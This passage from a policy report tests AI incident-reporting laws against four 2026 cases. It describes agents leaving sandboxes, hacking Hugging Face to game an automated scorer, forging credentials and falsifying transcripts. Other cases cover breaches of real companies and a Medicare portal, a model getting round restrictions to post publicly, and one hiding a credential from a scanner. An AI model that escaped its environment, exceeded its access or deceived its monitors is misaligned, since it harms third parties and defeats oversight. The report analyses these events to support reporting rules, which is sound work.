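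His distinction is useful for AI. One well-described near miss could reveal a flaw in a widely used model. But ranking developers by their number of near misses would mainly punish the one with the best monitoring. If a regulator publishes these counts by company, developers will have a reason to look less hard for near misses.

### How many reports an authority can read

The KevinMD essay estimated that US hospitals filed 30 million incident reports a year and spent 40 million hours writing, reading and acting on them. That is 80 minutes per report and, at $60 an hour, $2.4 billion a year. The figures are old and rough, but they include work that reporting laws rarely budget for.

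Pennsylvania shows how an agency's capacity to review reports can be limited. If staff at the Authority spent ten minutes on each of the 326,672 reports, they would need about 54,000 hours, or 34 people working full time for a year at 1,600 hours each. The Authority lists 36 staff, including its managers, lawyer and communications specialists. Its acute care budget comes to about $22 per report.

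An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee, but software can generate events quickly. Suppose it has five analysts who together work 8,000 hours a year. A first reading takes 15 minutes, and a close study, including questions to the developer, takes another 20 hours.

| Hypothetical reports a year | Hours to read them all | Further hours to study them all | Hours to read all and study 2% |
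|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 20,000 | 650 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 200,000 | 6,500 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 2,000,000 | 65,000 |

The team could study just under 400 reports a year in depth. If it received 10,000, it could still read them all but study only a few in depth. If it received 100,000, it could read less than a third of them.

Grouping repeated events helps more than hiring more staff. If a misconfigured tool causes 9,000 of the 10,000 events, the developer can describe the fault once and give the number of times it occurred. Software can also do some of the first reading, and both the NHS and Pennsylvania plan to use AI to analyse their reports. Software would save less time on the close studies, because people would still have to question engineers and judge whether the developer's fix is adequate.

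How the regulator chooses the 2 percent matters too. NHS England says staff can use harm grades to make sure someone looks at the most serious incidents first. That is sensible for protecting patients, but it means near misses are looked at last. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses needs a second way of choosing reports, such as taking the first report of each new kind of failure.

### Naming harmless events as triggers

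An AI law can collect below-threshold events in three ways. It can list some of them as fully reportable, as the National Quality Forum does with nine events that count whatever their outcome. It can require less detailed reports on a wider class of events, or it can call for periodic summaries.

When rules name particular events, the regulator gets full reports of them quickly, with penalties for failing to report. The main examples in AI rules are the theft of model weights, which the EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers, and some kinds of deception by a model, which the state laws cover. New York dropped its broader reporting triggers in March 2026.

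Lowering California's harm threshold, as critics have urged, would not replace such triggers, because it would still miss cases where a model enters a company's server and leaves without changing anything.

The disadvantage is that each named event carries the full duty, so drafters have to keep the list short. Named triggers suit the few events that cause no harm but that a regulator would still want to hear about the same week.

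### A lighter second level for AI

None of the three state laws has an equivalent of Pennsylvania's "incidents" category. California encourages reports of incidents with smaller models, but does not lower the level of harm required.

A second level could use the OECD's definitions, in which an AI *incident* has led to harm and an AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include more than near misses, because a flaw that nobody has yet triggered also counts. The definitions are not law, and "could plausibly lead" would be too loose for compulsory reporting, since almost any fault in a powerful model might plausibly contribute to harm somewhere.

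Healthcare has no settled definition of the narrower term "near miss" either. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (*Updating Eindhoven*, 2024) asked health professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries what makes an event a near miss, and found no clear agreement.

England's figures also suggest that people seldom report hazards in advance, perhaps because staff find it more natural to report an event than a worry. The national service lets staff record a risk before anything has happened, but it received only 9,230 such records in early 2026, compared with 804,069 incidents.

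A compulsory second level for AI would therefore work better if it were based on observable events. It could cover any time a model disabled a safeguard, used access the developer had not granted, or crossed the boundary of a test environment, whatever the result. Developers could report these events in monthly batches and group repeated failures together.

Suppose a developer's systems block 5,000 unauthorised connections in a month. One faulty tool caused 4,980 of them, and each of the other 20 had a different cause. The developer would send 21 short entries, and the regulator might ask for more detail on two or three.

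The law would also have to specify who can see the batches. If the enforcement agency can use any entry to start a case, developers will write as little as possible. But if the agency can't see any entries, a developer can hide a reportable incident in the batch, much as a Pennsylvania hospital can keep an event from the regulator by downgrading it. One compromise is to send the batches to a separate team of analysts. They could ask the developer to reconsider an entry, and would pass it to the enforcement agency only if it plainly met the definition of a critical safety incident.

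As with full reports, developers should face penalties for omissions and false statements, not for the number of events. Pennsylvania receives more than 300,000 incident reports a year without a daily fine for missing ones, so lower-level reporting may not need large penalties. But Pennsylvania's hospitals have had over 20 years to build a habit of reporting, and AI developers would be starting without one.

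### Summaries and internal monitoring

Periodic summaries are the least burdensome option and the one AI law already uses most. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use can reveal problems before a model goes on sale, but they summarise assessments of risk, and the law does not require a list of events. If a model switched off its monitoring 12 times in a quarter and the developer still judged the risk to be low, the summary might not mention any of them.

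California could fix this without requiring a separate report for each event. It could require every summary to state how often each main safeguard failed and briefly describe the first failure of each kind. These counts would still not show which developer was safest, but the state could ask, for example, why a safeguard's failures had risen from 12 in the spring to 90 by the autumn.

The EU relies more on companies to monitor their own systems. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. If a dispatcher catches the emergency-call software's mistake in time, the provider's monitoring should pick up the near miss, as long as the ambulance service shares the data. However, the provider does not have to tell anyone else about it.

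A pattern of such mistakes could trigger a different duty, under Article 20. A provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate at once and inform the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. One mistake that a dispatcher caught would probably not trigger this duty, but 30 in a month might. The provider has to judge when the pattern amounts to a risk. The Omnibus has postponed the Article 20 duty along with the other main obligations for high-risk systems.

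For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Code of Practice lists near misses as a possible reason for a company to reassess its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. But the Code's timetable for incident reports covers only serious incidents, so a signatory could revise its framework in response to a near miss without reporting it to the AI Office.

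## Testing the definitions on the AI agent breaches of 2026

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. Several times in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers or published material against instructions. The companies mentioned no injuries in their accounts of the four cases below, so these cases are a hard test for definitions that mostly depend on harm.

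The test assumes that every law was in force and covered the developer, that each model was large enough to count as a frontier model, and that both companies had to follow the EU's Code of Practice. No authority appears to have ruled on any of the four cases, so each classification is this report's own interpretation unless attributed to someone else.

### What happened in the four cases

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents running on these models were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but according to OpenAI's August technical report, they reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers,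 took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

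OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three breaches it found. The models had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

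- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

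The third case happened in Australia, where the national health insurance scheme is also called Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a Medicare statistics portal. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

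In the fourth case, an OpenAI model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The contest instructed entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

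### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face attack?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

The first reason is correct for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody was reported hurt, and the attack did not come close to the catastrophic threshold. The California Legislature defined property to include intangible property, so damage to Hugging Face's data would count towards the threshold's $1 billion, but neither company has reported a loss that large.

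KQED leaves out the fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, which requires no harm. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this kind, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit "this behavior". The attack therefore has to be checked against each part of the deception clause.

1. **Did the models use deceptive techniques?** Probably. Agents used forged credentials to take control of a server inside OpenAI's research network. Wijk and colleagues also found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, which are the records of what each agent did. All the false entries they found were small experiments.
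2. **Did they use them against the developer?** This is arguable. The agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could say that nobody deceives a developer without misleading its staff. But the server and the transcripts were OpenAI's, and a model that can fool the automated checks may never need to mislead a person.
3. **Were they trying to subvert controls or monitoring?** For the forged credentials, yes, because the server was there to control what the agents could fetch from outside. The case is weaker for the transcripts, since the agents wanted a passing score.
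4. **Did this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it?** Probably. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit flaws in other programs, and its instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw. OpenAI was not testing whether the agents would deceive it. The company could reply that a hacking test without safeguards invites models to defeat controls of every kind.
5. **Did the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?** This is the hardest part. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that the capabilities seen in tests also work in the real world. Catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But stealing code and credentials is a long way from killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

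On this reading, the attack was arguably reportable. KQED may be right that OpenAI had no duty to report it, but the evaluation exclusion does not establish that.

KQED was writing in July, a month before the evidence of forged credentials and false transcripts came out. OpenAI had the logs, but they were hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and used about $400,000 of AI processing to analyse them. If California's 15 days started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, they ended on 4 August, and the independent review didn't come out until 26 August. The deception clause therefore required a judgement about the agents' methods and purposes before investigators had finished working them out.

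Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the attack to California anyway, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

### The other three cases under the state laws

Anthropic's breaches do not fit any of California's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody reported an injury, and Anthropic says that none of the models deliberately tried to escape. The models used a connection that Anthropic and its testing partner had left open by mistake. Mythos 5 deceived the companies that installed its malicious package, but California's clause covers only deception of the developer.

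The Medicare breach falls outside the definitions for the same reasons. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, rated the breach's impact as "low", and a briefing for the responsible minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. The government later set up a task force and began considering compulsory reporting. A severity threshold would have excluded an event that the country's leaders wanted to hear about much sooner.

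The GitHub post is an even weaker case because the model posted openly, although it disobeyed an instruction and got around a restriction. A second event in OpenAI's account comes closer to meeting the deception clause. The same model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it, and told the user it was doing so. If hiding a credential from a scanner counts as deceiving the developer, this could meet the first half of the clause. However, the model was only trying to find other systems' answers to a problem, which hardly shows that a catastrophe has become more likely.

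New York and Illinois largely follow California's definition, so the results there are the same. The results would probably have been different under the text that New York signed in December 2025 and replaced in March 2026, because it also covered control failures and autonomous behaviour that showed an increased risk. Under that text, the attack on Hugging Face would very likely have qualified, and Anthropic's breaches probably would have too. The Medicare and GitHub cases would still have been doubtful.

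### The same cases under the EU AI Act

Article 73 does not cover any of the four cases, because it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or rank emergency calls. A research agent looking for health statistics, for example, is not a high-risk system.

Article 55 does cover models like these, but only if one of the Act's four harms occurred. For Hugging Face, two of them are worth considering:

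- **Serious harm to property.** The agents copied private code and data. Hugging Face could still use its own copies, so this would probably not count under the test in the European Commission's draft guidance for Article 73, which looks at whether the owner can still use the property.
- **A breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.** EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. If the stolen data included personal information about people in the EU, a regulator could argue that this harm occurred. OpenAI's report refers to "limited internal data" without saying whose it was.

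The Act's exclusion for testing before release may cover OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release, but it is a poor defence for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, but one of them ran commands on a Hugging Face server and another copied rows from a private dataset. Whether Article 55 applied could therefore depend on the few agents that ran on Sol.

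Bastians and Herbosch reasonably think that OpenAI had to report the attack, but the Act's wording is unclear enough that "arguable" is the safer classification. Anthropic's breaches are also arguable, because one model reached a company's production database, which may have contained personal data. The Medicare breach is probably outside Article 55, because it involved an unreleased model and an Australian government portal, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to personal information.

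The answer is clearest under the Code of Practice. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks as well as stolen weights, and act legal says the Code's reporting obligations apply throughout a model's life, not only after release. The attack on Hugging Face counts as such a breach. Anthropic's breaches probably do too, because they involved stolen credentials and malicious software. But as with stolen weights, a report may not be due if none of the Act's four harms occurred.

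| Case | California, New York and Illinois | Article 73 | Article 55 | Code's entry on cybersecurity breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | No | No | Arguable | Probably |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| OpenAI model posts to GitHub | No | No | No | No |

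None of the four cases is clearly reportable under any of the statutes, though one is arguably reportable under the state laws and two under Article 55. The voluntary Code clearly covers only one.

The companies' dealings with the Commission do not clarify what Article 55 requires. Both companies told the Commission about their breaches before publishing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed an incident report about a German wiki for software developers, which its agents had used as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The edits were a large-scale nuisance, but they are hard to match with any of the four harms. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé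 un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not file a formal report on the separate "RubyGems" incident. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to be reportable.

In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI similarly complained that the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment.

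The AI Office can formally request information from providers of general-purpose models without waiting for incident reports, but it has to know what to ask about. It first made such a request on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### A clause that ignores the outcome

An AI clause modelled on the National Quality Forum's nine outcome-independent events could read:

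> A developer must report, regardless of the outcome, any occasion on which an AI model that it is training, testing or using:
>
> (a) enters another party's computer system or account, or changes anything there, without that party's permission; or
>
> (b) reaches an outside system from an environment that the developer meant to isolate from that system.
>
> Ordinary use of a public website counts as use with permission. The developer may report occasions with the same cause together.

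The developer does not have to measure harm, judge whether anyone could have prevented the event, or decide whether a model was being deceptive. The clause does not exclude evaluations, because all four cases happened during tests or internal research. If a test stays inside its environment, the developer has nothing to report, however badly the model behaves there. This should address the objection developers might raise that the clause would punish those who test the most.

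| Case | Part (a): no permission from the other party | Part (b): closed environment | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Probably not, since the task seems to have required web access | Yes |
| GitHub post | No, because anyone may submit a proposal there | Yes | Yes |

All four cases are reportable under this clause, and three would be under part (a) alone. Part (b) is for cases like the GitHub one, where the model broke its developer's rules but not the other party's.

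Part (a) is also harder to game than part (b), because a developer cannot give permission on behalf of Hugging Face or the Australian government, however broad the permissions it writes for its own models. Under part (b), it could claim afterwards that it had meant the environment to be open. The law could prevent this by requiring developers to record, before each test, which outside systems the model may reach.

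The clause might miss the German wiki, because anyone could edit the pages. ABC Color reports that some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, but part (a) would not cover a failed attempt. The clause would also not cover a takeover of the developer's own systems. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. The clause would need a third part to cover that kind of warning.

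The clause also does not apply to models that customers are using. If a criminal used a model to break into a bank, the developer might have little information about what happened, and covering such cases could lead to far more reports. A separate rule would suit them better.

### The trivial events it would also catch

A definition that ignores outcomes will bring in some events that do not matter. One comes from the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI found two accounts on other services that its agents had opened and read without using them any further. Other plausible examples are:

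- an agent logs in to a demonstration account with a password that it found in a public tutorial
- an agent follows an old link that still opens somebody's private document, and closes it again
- a test environment that should be offline downloads a routine software update because an engineer left a connection open
- an agent looks something up in a partner company's database the day after the contract expired
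- a model posts harmless results to a public forum instead of an internal one

The third and fifth fall under part (b), which is likely to produce most of the trivial reports. A law could let developers report part (b) events in monthly batches unless the model also entered someone else's system. The GitHub post would then appear as one line in a batch.

OpenAI's notifications give a rough idea of the number of reports. By early October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving agents that acted in unintended ways, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its review covered tests going back to November 2025, so that is roughly nine organisations a month. The number of reports could be lower, since one fault can affect several organisations, or higher, since the review was still going on.

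Suppose each notification became one report and five developers each sent 100. The five analysts in the earlier example could easily read all 500 reports but would have time to study only about 390 in depth.

Anthropic's review suggests that breaches of outside systems may be rare relative to the amount of testing. Six of the 141,006 runs reviewed led to a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate comes from one company's search of its own hacking tests, and it may differ for other kinds of test.

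### How the disclosure dates compare with the legal deadlines

We can compare the companies' disclosures with the deadlines as if each case had been reportable. Each deadline below runs from the date the developer is known to have identified the event.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 8–13 July | From April | 18 June, US time |
| Developer identified it | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
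| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 23 July | 27 July | 15 August |
| Five days (the Code) | 25 July | 29 July | 17 August |
| 15 days (California) | 4 August | 8 August | 27 August |
| Developer told the organisation affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | Late September, by the prime minister |

These dates show how quickly each company was able to say something, but not when it told the authorities named in the laws. The Commission would not say when it received even the report on the German wiki (Fortune, 2026).

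In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was faster than every deadline. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on the third day, although it could not reach one of them at first. Both companies would have had little difficulty meeting a 72-hour rule once they knew what had happened.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its first message about four weeks after its internal record, so it would have missed all three deadlines. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better "to inform even with partial information". The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. A reporting law that specifies who must receive the report avoids that delay.

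OpenAI has not published the date of the GitHub post. It disclosed the case on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access to the model, so the post was probably more than 15 days old by then.

All these deadlines start late because the companies took so long to notice the breaches. Anthropic's earliest breach was about three months old when the company found it, and the first two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Medicare breach was up to 55 days old when OpenAI recorded it.

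The model clause could have led to a report on OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents used exposed credentials to create a collection of files on Hugging Face's platform. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed that some agents had reached the internet without permission, which was enough to qualify under part (b). If the team's observation had started a 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the attack, but a regulator could still have asked why agents in a closed environment were reaching the internet.

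Companies can shorten these gaps by monitoring their models as they run. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had begun monitoring training in real time, with an alarm for unintended internet contact. When one of its agents later breached a New South Wales government system, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours.

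## Revising a definition and keeping the record comparable

A list of reportable events goes out of date if nobody revises it, but each revision makes new figures harder to compare with old ones. The US list of serious reportable events (SREs) went 14 years between editions. England has changed its list of Never Events so often that officials struggle to tell whether the events are becoming rarer. The AI laws are only starting to produce records, so their drafters can still plan for revision before there are trends that a new definition would disrupt.

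### How the National Quality Forum updated its list

The Forum began its update in 2023. Three expert panels reviewed more than 70 candidate events, and the public could comment during three periods. The candidates seem to include the 29 events on the 2011 list. If so, more than 40 were new, and only five of those were added to the updated list.

The Forum set a voting threshold for removing an event as well as for adding one, so existing events on which the experts could not agree, such as sexual abuse and assault, stayed on the list. This default may lead hospitals to file some unnecessary reports, but it protects the record, because dropping an event by mistake ends the series of figures that might have shown the mistake. However, entries can stay on the list even if few experts would now vote to add them.

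The changes that the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum describe affect old figures in different ways:

| Change | Events | Can analysts recount the old reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Surgery at the wrong site, on the wrong patient and of the wrong kind became one event | Yes, by adding the three old totals |
| Absorbed by other entries | Electric shocks now belong under devices or fires, and abductions under missing patients | Only if they have the details of each case |
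| Removed | Care by someone impersonating a health professional; serious physical assault | Yes, by leaving these events out of the old totals |
| Added | Radiotherapy errors, equipment fires, MRI burns, harm to newborns, unrecognised deterioration | Only if hospitals recorded them for another purpose |

The experts removed impersonation and assault because hospitals cannot easily prevent them and because the police and other bodies already investigate them. They also removed harm to staff from all but three entries because they thought it needed its own list.

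Widening an entry causes the most trouble for analysts. Under the 2011 edition, hospitals did not have to report an unscreened object in the MRI scanner room if nobody was hurt, so nobody can count those cases reliably now. If a state adopted the new entry, which includes harmless cases, and its MRI reports rose from one a year to 15, analysts could not tell from the increase whether safety had changed. In general, analysts can apply a narrower definition to old reports by discarding those that no longer qualify, but they lack records of the extra events that a broader definition would cover.

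The update also extended the list to every kind of patient care, including home visits and online appointments. Totals may rise because more organisations are reporting.

### England's changing list

NHS England says in its consultation findings that trends in Never Events are hard to assess because it has regularly updated both the list and the definition. It looked at each type of event separately and could still see that those with strong safeguards had declined. Counts for an entry that keeps the same wording can show a trend even when changes to the list make the overall total hard to compare over time.

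Analysts can also adjust for some of England's changes. For instance, England stopped counting wrong-tooth extractions in April 2021, so an analyst could remove them from earlier years too, provided the records identify them.

How often the list changes also affects which years can be compared. Fifteen years of data allow 14 comparisons between consecutive years. If the list changes every January, none of those comparisons is between two years that used the same list. If it changes every third January, ten of them are. If it never changes, all 14 are, but the list may omit the events that people most need to know about.

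### Many versions of one list

The US states add another difficulty because they adopt and reword the Forum's list at different times. If 20 states adopted the new radiotherapy entry in 2027 and another ten in 2029, the national total would jump twice, even with no change in the number of errors hospitals made. A researcher could avoid this by following only the states whose wording stayed the same, but would then have no national figure.

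The Forum wrote detailed guidance on each event partly so that analysts could combine figures from different places. The guidance alone isn't enough, because a state's own wording overrides it. The Joint Commission's list will be easier to compare from January 2027, when it will consist of the Forum's events plus three about violence against staff, which an analyst could exclude.

### Who can change the AI definitions

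In California, only the Legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident. State law requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update three other definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Those terms determine which developers must report and which models the duty covers, but not which events are reportable.

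The Committee's analysis also shows that lawmakers narrowed the definition to address opponents' concerns, limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

California's yearly incident summaries will not fill the gap left by the review. They cover critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed and can omit events outside the definition, so legislators could read several years of summaries without learning what the definition misses.

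New York gives its regulator more power. The Department of Financial Services can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. For example, it could use a rule to explain when a developer has lost control of a model. It probably could not remove the requirement that the loss of control cause death or injury, because its rules must stay within the statute. From 2028 the department must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the Act. Unlike California's review, the report can cover the definition of an incident.

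Illinois has its definition in a statute too, so changing the words is a job for the state's legislature.

The European Commission can revise its guidance on serious incidents without lawmakers' approval, but guidance only interprets the definition. A new version of the Code of Practice could add kinds of event or shorten deadlines, though only for companies that sign it. Changing the definition requires an amendment to the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took about eight months to go from proposal to law and did not change the definition of a serious incident.

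Federal rules could also alter the states' records. California and New York can each designate a federal reporting standard that developers may follow instead of the state's. Developers in New York that choose this option must send the department copies of their federal reports. This keeps the reports in one place, but the department would need to note which definition each developer used.

### Proposals to amend California's law

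Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The deception clause could be read differently, but developers now have reason to think they need not report a similar attack. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

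On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked for California's AI law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it described as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls and compromise" that party's confidential information (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

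This description would cover the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches without anyone having to measure harm. It would probably also cover the Australian Medicare portal, if the program files that the agent read were confidential. But it covers only incidents that compromise confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that bypassed a hospital's security and did great damage by deleting records without reading them. The published quotations also don't make clear whether OpenAI wanted developers to report these incidents to the state or only to watch for them.

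The request came ten days before the end of California's legislative session, which Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* dates to 31 August. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* reports that Newsom had signed 22 of the session's 25 major privacy and AI bills by the end of September. Two of the new laws set standards for independent AI auditors, but none of the 22 seems to have changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

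The pressure for change has continued. In November, the governor's advisers proposed the 48-hour deadline. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It adds that early decisions, such as how to sort incoming information, will shape the state's approach for years.

New York lawmakers have proposed a second RAISE Act. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* says the bill would impose daily fines and extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. If it passes, reports could increase simply because more companies have to file them, so the state should publish separate figures for the developers that were covered before the change.

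### A procedure for revising an AI definition

A legislature could start by setting dates for revising the list. A regulator might collect suggestions every year but change the list only every third January, apart from corrections and urgent additions. Healthcare offers little evidence on the best interval. No regular cycle prevented a 14-year gap between the Forum's revisions, and England has so far only raised the idea of a review about every three years, in a consultation. California and New York require yearly reviews by law, but neither state has published one yet.

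A catch-all clause can bring in new kinds of event between reviews. The Joint Commission has used its general harm definition this way for years. An AI version also needs to cover harmless events, and nobody has tested a clause that does. Such a clause might require a report whenever a model defeats a safeguard that the developer relies on in its published safety framework, even if the event is not on the list. The regulator should count these reports separately. If several developers report the same kind of failure, the next review can give it its own entry.

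When the definition does change, the regulator should publish figures under both versions. Minnesota did this after adding four categories in 2014. Suppose an AI law drops its requirement for an injury in 2029:

| Hypothetical incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition, injury required | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| New definition, no injury required | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Published figures without a recount | 4 | 5 | 30 |

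Without a recount, incidents seem to have increased sixfold in 2029. Under either definition, the real increase was between 15 and 20 percent.

The old definition is easy to apply to the 2029 reports, because the regulator only has to pick out the six with injuries. The regulator can fill in the figures of 22 and 26 only if developers recorded harmless events in 2027 and 2028. This is another reason to collect below-threshold events in monthly batches. Even if nobody studies most of the entries when they arrive, they allow a later legislature to broaden the definition without losing the trend.

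The last step is to agree on a core definition that every jurisdiction leaves unchanged, with local additions counted separately. The three states already have most of one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that California and New York define catastrophic risk the same way. New York and Illinois also have similar deadlines. Hochul's announcement mentioned only one trigger for New York's 72-hour deadline, a developer determining that an incident occurred. But Davis Wright Tremaine says the amended Act also starts the 72 hours when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe one occurred, so a slow internal review would not postpone a report.

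However, no agreement requires the states to keep their definitions aligned. If California adopted OpenAI's proposal and New York clarified its own wording by rule, their figures could diverge within a year. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard, but this is a political strategy that does not bind any state.

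AI incident reporting also has a problem with double counting that hospitals mostly avoid. A patient's fall happens in one state, but a developer might have to report a single model's escape to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Adding up their totals would count the incident four times. Using the same reference number on every report of an incident would prevent this. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Analysts with access to the full reports could remove duplicates and classify every incident under one definition, even where the states' definitions differed.
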